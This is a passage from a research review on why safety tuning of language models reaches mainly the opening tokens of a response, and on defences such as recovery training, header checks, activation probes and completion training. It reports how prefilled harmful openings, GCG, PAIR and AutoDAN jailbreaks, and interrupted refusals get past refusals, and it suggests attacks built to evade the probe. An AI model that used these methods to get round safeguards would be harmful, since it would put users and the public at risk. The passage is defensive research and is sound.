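They treat such tokens as signs that safety tuning is incomplete, but the definition alone does not support this. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so if tuning raises one token's probability, it must lower another's, which makes that other token base-favoured. If tuning taught a model to start its responses with "I" instead of "Sure", "Sure" would be base-favoured because the tuning had worked. There are no base-favoured tokens only when the two models' distributions are identical. The version of the measure used for training picks the 100 tokens with the largest difference in logits, so it always returns 100 tokens.

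Any evidence must therefore come from the number and position of base-favoured tokens. Bach and colleagues counted about 45 in harmful answers at the first three positions and about 35 from the sixteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Tuning evidently changed more tokens in harmful contexts, but the count falls along the response, whereas incomplete learning is supposed to affect the later part. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to competition between the old and new preferences, and the later ones to a weak training signal. Almost any pattern of counts would fit this account, because it explains each end of the response differently.

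The tokens were mostly formatting, such as line breaks, brackets and the marker that ends a text. Differences in these are natural between a model that continues documents and one that answers questions. The comparison also paired the base model of Llama-3.1-8B with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, so some of the differences may not come from tuning.

Bach and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its responses with the first four tokens of harmful answers. They then lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the difference. The attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty would have had no effect if tuning had left the predictions after the fourth token unchanged, so the tuned model probably still favoured safer text at those positions, but too weakly to change what it wrote.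 The penalty also raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, a very large change, and some of the responses counted as safe may have been poor answers.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations of Young, Lyu and Bach all predict that the first tokens change most when a model opens with its refusal. Their predictions differ when the model decides later whether to refuse. In *ShallowDefend*, the effect of safety training peaked near this later decision. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, which shows that the reply depended on it. Young's analysis predicts this result, because training acts where the reply could still turn out harmful or harmless. The result is hard to reconcile with Bach's explanation, in which the signal weakens steadily from the first token. Lyu's explanation can accommodate it, because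 a decision is hard to predict and the text that follows is easier.

To separate Young's explanation from Lyu's, researchers could train a model on refusals that all open the same way but continue in wording that is hard to predict. If predictability explains the concentration on early tokens, the model's predictions for later tokens should change substantially. If harm explains it, the varied wording should make no difference, because every version is equally safe. The experiment would need to include both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy RLHF, in which the model trains on its own responses, because Young's theorem applies only to on-policy RLHF.

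The training data can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues' staged DPO reached deeper into responses with the same preference data. Updating the reference model between stages loosens the constraint that keeps the model close to the original base model, much as a larger $\lambda$ would. Without a sharp harm horizon, a larger $\lambda$ makes the best solution reach deeper. Young, Lyu and Bach each propose a way to add a training signal later in the response. Success with any of these methods would do little to show which explanation is right, because all three explanations imply that such a signal should help.

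### Models that do not write from left to right

If the order of writing were the cause, a model that writes in a different order should behave differently. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Such a model starts with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once and keeps some of the predictions, which can be anywhere in the response, so it can write the end of a sentence before the beginning.

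The tuned versions still place refusals at the start of their responses. On a standard set of harmful requests, 97% of LLaDA's safe responses used the same stock apology. In both models, "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of steps, at positions 2% to 8% of the way through the response.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a sentence's position matters. They fixed either an agreeable sentence or a refusal somewhere in a 128-token response before the first step, then let the model fill in the rest. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model classified as unsafe.

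| Model and inserted sentence | None | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, tuned, agreeable | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, tuned, agreeable | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA, base, agreeable | 86.3 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 88.8 |
| Dream, base, agreeable | 66.5 | 93.3 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
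| Dream, base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

The opening had the strongest effect in every row, even though diffusion models can write it last. A sentence near the end also had some effect, especially in LLaDA, because a diffusion model uses the text on both sides of a blank to fill it. The base models followed an inserted refusal much as autoregressive base models do, so the tendency to keep a text consistent does not depend on writing from left to right.

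All the sentences in this experiment were in place before the first step, so it varied their position but not their timing. To test timing, another experiment took 100 harmful prompts and, at one chosen step, fixed "sorry" or "can't" wherever either was the model's top prediction. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but after about the eighth step it made little difference. Part of that decline may come from the method itself, which works only where a refusal word is already the top prediction and has fewer blanks to fill at later steps.

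In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal token was the leading prediction at some point among the first 16 positions, but the model fixed one in place in only 4% of cases. The refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average in LLaDA's unsafe responses and 21 in its safe ones, compared with 5 and 19 for Dream.

These results weaken the claim that autoregressive training causes shallow alignment, especially the argument from gradient decay, which depends on tokens following one another in a single direction. A simpler explanation for why refusals appear at the start is that people and chat models nearly always put them there in the training examples. Young's reasoning could still hold under a different generation order if "early" means the tokens that a model fixes first, because those tokens limit what the rest can be.

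But Wang and colleagues mainly measured how much different parts of a response influence its safety, not how much tuning changed those parts. They compared the base and tuned models' probabilities only over the first eight steps and the first eight positions, to choose a list of refusal tokens. It is still unknown whether tuning left the later steps and positions of a diffusion model close to its base version.

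## Attempts to make safety training reach deeper (2024 onward)

If a model is vulnerable because safety tuning mainly changed the opening of its responses, training that changes later tokens should make it safer. Researchers have tried such training since 2024, and their results also test the shallow safety alignment hypothesis. The most informative results come from attacks unlike the training examples, because a model can learn to resist a familiar attack without becoming safer in general.

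### Refusing after a harmful start

Qi and colleagues built training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal takes over. Each of these recovery examples combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. Ordinary training data contain almost no examples of this kind. The training minimises

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

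The first term teaches the model to refuse after a harmful opening. Half the time $k$ is zero, so training also covers ordinary refusals. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$ to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The team applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests and about 160 updates. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses before and after this training.

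| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 10 tokens fixed | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| First 20 tokens fixed | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffixes, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

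The forced openings resemble the training examples, so the first four rows mainly show that the model learned what it had practised. The other rows are a better test of the hypothesis. GCG and varied sampling work largely by changing how a response begins, so a model that can abandon a bad opening should resist them. Recovery training helped against both, but on HEx-PHI the GCG suffixes still worked half as often as before. One likely reason is that a suffix stays in the prompt while the model responds. Arditi and colleagues found one that weakened a small model's refusal signal before the model had written anything, and such a suffix could also hamper a later recovery.

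Qi and colleagues compared their model with the original, which had received no extra training. Lyu and colleagues later used the same 256 examples to add the missing control, a model further trained only on ordinary refusals. This version of Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 75.3% of the time when the first 25 tokens of its answer were harmful. The version trained on refusals that followed a harmful opening failed only 3.8% of the time, so extra refusal training alone cannot explain the improvement.

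General helpfulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval contains few harmless requests that look harmful, so it barely measures over-refusal.

Recovery training also made refusal somewhat harder to remove. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 100 harmful examples, the recovery-trained model gave harmful output 55.2% of the time and the original model 88.9%. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 2.1% and 23.4%. Adding their separate fine-tuning defence, the constraint on early tokens, protected much better against harmful examples, but the combination was not consistently better than the constraint alone.

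### A penalty for failing to recover

Young reached a similar remedy from theory. In Young's analysis, ordinary training gives no signal at positions where the harm is already settled, so the objective has to reward recovery there directly. The added penalty is

$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(1-P_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is a collection of harmful texts, and $R$ is a set of recovery tokens such as "Sorry". The penalty at each position is the probability that the model does not produce a recovery token there. $\mu$ sets the penalty's overall strength, and a $\gamma$ below 1 weakens it at later positions.

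Beyond the point where harm is settled, the best model has a simple form. If the base model would produce a recovery token with probability $p_0$, the new probability is

$$P^*(R\mid y_{<t}) = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\Big)$$

A penalty of 3 therefore multiplies the odds of recovery by $e^3$, or about 20. A base probability of 0.01 would rise to about 0.17. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, however, a penalty that starts at 3 shrinks to 0.4 by the twentieth token, where the probability of recovery is only 0.015. Doubling $\mu$ would extend the protection by fewer than seven tokens. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 protects every position equally, but the total divergence from the base model then grows with the length of the response, which Young expects to cause some loss of fluency or knowledge.

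The loss that Qi and colleagues use on recovery examples differs from Young's penalty and should teach recovery faster where it is rarest. When the recovery token has a probability of 0.01, their loss raises its logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, compared with about 0.03 for Young's penalty with $\mu$ = 3. The optimum above assumes that training continues until it is reached.

Young ran no experiments. One of the suggested recovery tokens, "I", begins many sentences besides refusals, so a model could lower its penalty without stopping. Young notes that breaking off partway may sometimes be worse than finishing a response and adding context.

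### Longer harmful openings

Qi and colleagues trained on openings of at most 100 tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a team from ByteDance and three universities tested whether the effect of such training holds for longer openings. The team removed the safeguards from a GPT model and had it write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. It then gave other models the beginning of these answers, let each model write 50 more tokens and searched those tokens for refusal phrases.

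Models with recovery training refused less often as the harmful opening grew longer, and at 500 tokens they refused about 40% of the time. Untreated models almost never refused at that length, so the training still had an effect well beyond the lengths it covered. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens already in place, and includes two defences from the same study that act while the model is writing. The last column covers harmless XSTest questions.

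| Defence | AdvBench refused | HEx-PHI refused | StrongREJECT refused | Safe questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Assistant header re-inserted | 90.8% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the re-inserted header | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the 0.4% must count only the probe's flags, which are in addition to the model's own refusals, because a check during writing cannot undo a refusal the model has already made. The 12.8% for recovery training is ambiguous. The table presents it as a rate, which would be slightly below the original model's, but the accompanying text describes it as an increase over the original model, which would bring the total to about 27%.

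Recovery training also did less against disguised requests. On 50 AdvBench prompts, it lowered GCG's success rate against Gemma-2-9B from 56% to 18%, but PAIR's fell only from 70% to 60%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which searches for natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, rose from 92% to 94%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR's fell from 18% to 6% and AutoDAN's from 58% to 2%, though that model also refused harmless questions more often.

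The Gemma results fit the idea that recovery training helps against attacks that work through the opening of a response, but helps little when a request's wording keeps the model from treating it as harmful. Consistency training and HARC address such disguised requests more directly. The Llama-2 results are harder to interpret because a generally more cautious model would also resist disguised requests.

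### Opening the assistant's turn again

The assistant header is the group of chat-template tokens that opens the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes two ways to use it as a safety check. In the simpler one, the system pauses the response at regular intervals, copies the conversation so far and adds the header to the copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original response and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and resumes the response.

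Re-inserting the assistant header requires no training, and it worked on Claude Sonnet 4. When its response opened with 100 harmful tokens, Claude refused less than 25% of the AdvBench requests. As the openings grew to 2,500 tokens, its refusal rate on four sets of requests fell to between 0% and 15%. Re-inserting the header restored refusals to at least 90% at every depth. The team had no access to Claude's activations or its exact template, so it approximated the header by adding another assistant turn.

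The header check works better on models that already refuse readily. With the check, the average success rate across four kinds of prompt attack on the AdvBench sample was 4.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 19.5% on Gemma-2-9B, but 60% on Ministral-8B, which was easy to jailbreak to begin with.

The other version replaces the short continuation with a linear probe on the activations at the header. The probe was trained on about 600,000 points along harmful and harmless responses, and it classified more than 99.5% of held-out points correctly. In the open models tested, it detected nearly all harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, and it lowered the average success rate of the four prompt attacks on Gemma-2-9B from 76.5% to 2%.

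The results on forced openings may somewhat overstate how well the probe works. Its harmful training examples and the test openings both came from a GPT model without safeguards, so the probe could have learned that model's style. But the probe also worked on the prompt attacks, where the model under test wrote the harmful text itself, so style cannot fully explain the results.

Neither check deepens safety tuning in the sense of the hypothesis, because the model's probabilities at ordinary positions stay the same. The header creates a new opening mid-response where the existing tuning can act. It works, as one would expect if safety tuning had taught models to refuse mainly at the start of a turn.

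The probe held up better than recovery training when the team fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmless Alpaca instructions. With a 100-token harmful opening, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% within 50 fine-tuning steps, while the probe still caught over 99% of cases after 1,000 steps. The probe did much worse against AutoDAN, which got past it up to 50% of the time after 500 steps.

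Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and uses two or three megabytes of memory. A separate guard model takes nearly half a second and uses more than 900 megabytes to read a 10,000-token response. A few harmful tokens may still reach the user before a check runs. Both versions need an operator who controls the software, since anyone running an open model can switch them off.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

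A model can also fail after it has started to refuse. Lyu and colleagues interrupted refusals at random points with the start of a harmful answer and let the models continue. More than 75% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B did not return to a refusal. Any continuation without a refusal phrase counted as a success for the attacker, so some of these continuations may have been confused or useless.

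Lyu and colleagues regard this as a wider problem than shallow alignment, since the model had already been refusing for many tokens. But the shallow-alignment hypothesis also predicts this result. If tuning left the later predictions close to the base model's, the aligned model should continue whatever text comes last, as a base model would. The result still counts against defences that protect only the opening of a response. It also shows that token depth alone does not describe how far safety tuning reaches, because a model that recovers fifty tokens into a harmful answer may still fail when a refusal is interrupted at the same depth.

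Their remedy trains on the interruptions that the model handles worst. For each harmful request, the program tries 32 random points in a refusal and scores each resulting state $\tau$ by

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log p_\theta(h_{\text{next}}\mid\tau)\;-\;\max_{j}\frac{1}{|r_j|}\log p_\theta(r_j\mid\tau)$$

Here $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next $n$ tokens of the harmful answer, and the $r_j$ are four stock refusals. If the average log-probability per token is −1 for the harmful text and −3 for the most likely refusal, the score is 2. If they are −2 and −1.5, the score is −0.5. The program picks the state with the highest score and trains the model to refuse from there.

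The next table compares three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same data. It gives the percentage of responses with no refusal, by the length of the harmful text.

| Training | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
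| Recovery from worst interruptions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training models to recover from harmful openings cut their failure rate on interruptions from 76.6% to 18.4%, even though the training included no interruptions. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless say that this recovery transfers poorly. Training on interruptions also greatly reduced failures on harmful openings, so both methods seem to teach a fairly general habit of leaving a harmful answer. That habit weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Training used 50 tokens of harmful text, and when the opening had 100, models trained by either method failed about a fifth of the time.

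Training on interruptions didn't always work better than ordinary recovery training. On Gemma-2-9B, it left more failures when there were 25 harmful tokens at the start (13.8% against 7.1%).

It did help against attacks that change only the prompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and the rates for three other attacks, all below 8% to begin with, fell to 1% or less. Because these comparisons are with the original model, they don't show whether the interruptions helped more than ordinary recovery examples would have. The training included harmless instructions to protect helpfulness, but the published results include no measure of helpfulness or over-refusal.

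### Completing the change from the base model

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, try to complete the learning that safety tuning leaves unfinished. Penalising tokens the base model favours during generation had sharply reduced harmful output, but this requires running the base model alongside the aligned one. Their completion training builds the change in token preferences into the aligned model's weights instead.

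The training has two parts. One gives the model a teacher whose logits are

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

If the aligned model gives a token a logit of 2 and the base model gives it 1, the teacher gives it 2.2. The teacher thus moves each logit further in the direction that tuning had moved it. The other part applies to harmful text. It selects the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the aligned model, and penalises the square of the student's logit for each.

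Bach and colleagues describe this squared penalty as suppressing the tokens, but it pulls their logits towards zero, which raises any that are negative. The experiments train on both parts together, so they do not show how much the penalty contributes.

The results varied widely across models. The table shows how often forced openings succeeded, and how often models gave harmful responses to plain requests after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

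| Model | Forced openings, before | Forced openings, after | After fine-tuning, original | After fine-tuning, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Scores on five tests of general ability fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Those tests would not reveal over-refusal.

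Completion training changes a model's predictions more broadly than recovery training, which teaches the model to turn back. It showed no clear advantage on Llama-2, the only model on which Bach and colleagues compared the two methods. Forced openings succeeded 0.5% of the time after completion training and 0.8% after recovery training, and 4.4% of each model's responses were harmful after fine-tuning.

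In Qwen3-8B, the number of safe responses that reasoned explicitly about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384 after training. Bach and colleagues suggest that deeper alignment unlocks deliberation. Qwen3 could already reason before this training, though, so a simpler explanation is that it used this ability more often when a response began badly.

They also used completion training to restore models whose refusals had weakened during fine-tuning. This cut harmful responses to plain requests to 1% or less in three models. But a restored model still failed 44.5% of the time in a test with forced openings, close to the 47.4% rate before any fine-tuning. Restoring ordinary refusals is evidently much easier than restoring or adding depth.

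### Different results for the same defence

Three teams tested recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG, and their results differ by a factor of about 20.

| Study and test prompts | Original model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Bach and colleagues, AdvBench | 51.0% | 1.6% |
| *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 AdvBench prompts | 72.0% | 34.0% |
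| *Any-Depth Alignment*, JailbreakBench | 68.0% | 29.0% |

Part of the gap probably comes from how the teams summarised their runs. GCG is a random search that sometimes finds nothing. Qi and colleagues ran it ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful runs to estimate the worst case. If three runs reached 19% and the other seven reached zero, the average over all ten would be 5.7%.

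Bach and colleagues report a standard deviation of 42.9 points around their 51.0% for the original model, which suggests that some runs succeeded almost every time and others almost never. The criteria for success also differed. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harm score, while *Any-Depth Alignment* counted an attack as successful if it triggered no refusal.

Such numbers cannot be used to rank defences across papers, and even within one paper, small differences mean little. Bach and colleagues measured 0.4% for completion training and 1.6% for recovery training, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 3.6 points, so the two are indistinguishable. Still, recovery training at least roughly halved GCG's success on this model in all three studies, so the improvement does not depend on one team's choice of judge or prompts, although its size does.

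### Other changes to training

DeepRefusal, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, removes the refusal direction from a model's activations at random layers and token positions during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. This defends against attacks that edit activations as well as those that force the opening of a response. The protection may be narrower than that suggests, because Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, and training with one removed might not protect against attacks on the others.

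Kumar and colleagues' staged DPO doesn't need unnatural examples in which an answer breaks off, but it requires several stages of training. The evidence that it affects later tokens is a change in the model's probabilities, which is less direct than testing whether the model abandons a harmful answer it has begun.

Three other methods, Alignment-Weighted DPO, ShallowDefend and SAVeR$^2$, have the model reason about a request before it replies. Alignment-Weighted DPO gives the reasoning and the final answer separate weights in the preference loss, so training can focus on whichever part went wrong. All three methods use extra tokens on every reply that includes this reasoning. They also move the decision to comply or refuse away from the first token, without necessarily spreading it across many tokens. In ShallowDefend, the rest of the reply depends on that decision, so someone who can write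 the part of the response containing it could still steer the rest.

### Attackers who know the defence

Someone who knows how a defence works can often design an attack around it, so success rates for standard attacks are a lower limit on the rate a determined attacker could achieve. The next table compares the five defences that have the most detailed results.

| Defence | What it changes | Where it works well | Where it still fails | Measured cost |
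|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Weights | Short harmful openings | Long openings, and disguised requests to Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval win rate down 2.3 points |
| Header check | Nothing in the model | Long openings, including on Claude Sonnet 4 | Models that rarely refuse | 6.2% of safe questions flagged on Gemma-2-9B |
| Header probe | Adds a classifier | Long openings and most prompt attacks | AutoDAN after fine-tuning | 0.4% of safe questions flagged on Gemma-2-9B, about 25 ms per check |
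| Training on interruptions | Weights | Harmful text inside a refusal | Openings longer than those in training | None reported |
| Completion training | Weights | Forced openings on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Forced openings on Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 1.2 points on tests of ability |

None of these teams reports an attack designed specifically to defeat its own defence. Qi and colleagues searched for new suffixes against the recovery-trained model, but they still looked for ones that would produce an agreeable opening, which that model had learned to abandon. They say that future adaptive attacks may get past the defence. Lyu and colleagues ran their prompt attacks with default settings. Their training searches for the model's weakest points, but only among 32 random interruptions at a time.

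*Any-Depth Alignment* tested the probe on attacks that predate it and so were not designed to evade it. A fair test would use attacks that try to keep the harm signal at the header low while the model continues writing harmful text. CodeAttack prompts already produce a weak harm signal in other models.

Other teams came closest to testing recovery examples adaptively, by looking for situations that the training had left out. Longer openings cut the refusal rate to about 40%, and interrupted refusals raised the failure rate with 25 harmful tokens from 3.8% to 18.4%. The teams found both weaknesses without any optimisation against the defended model.
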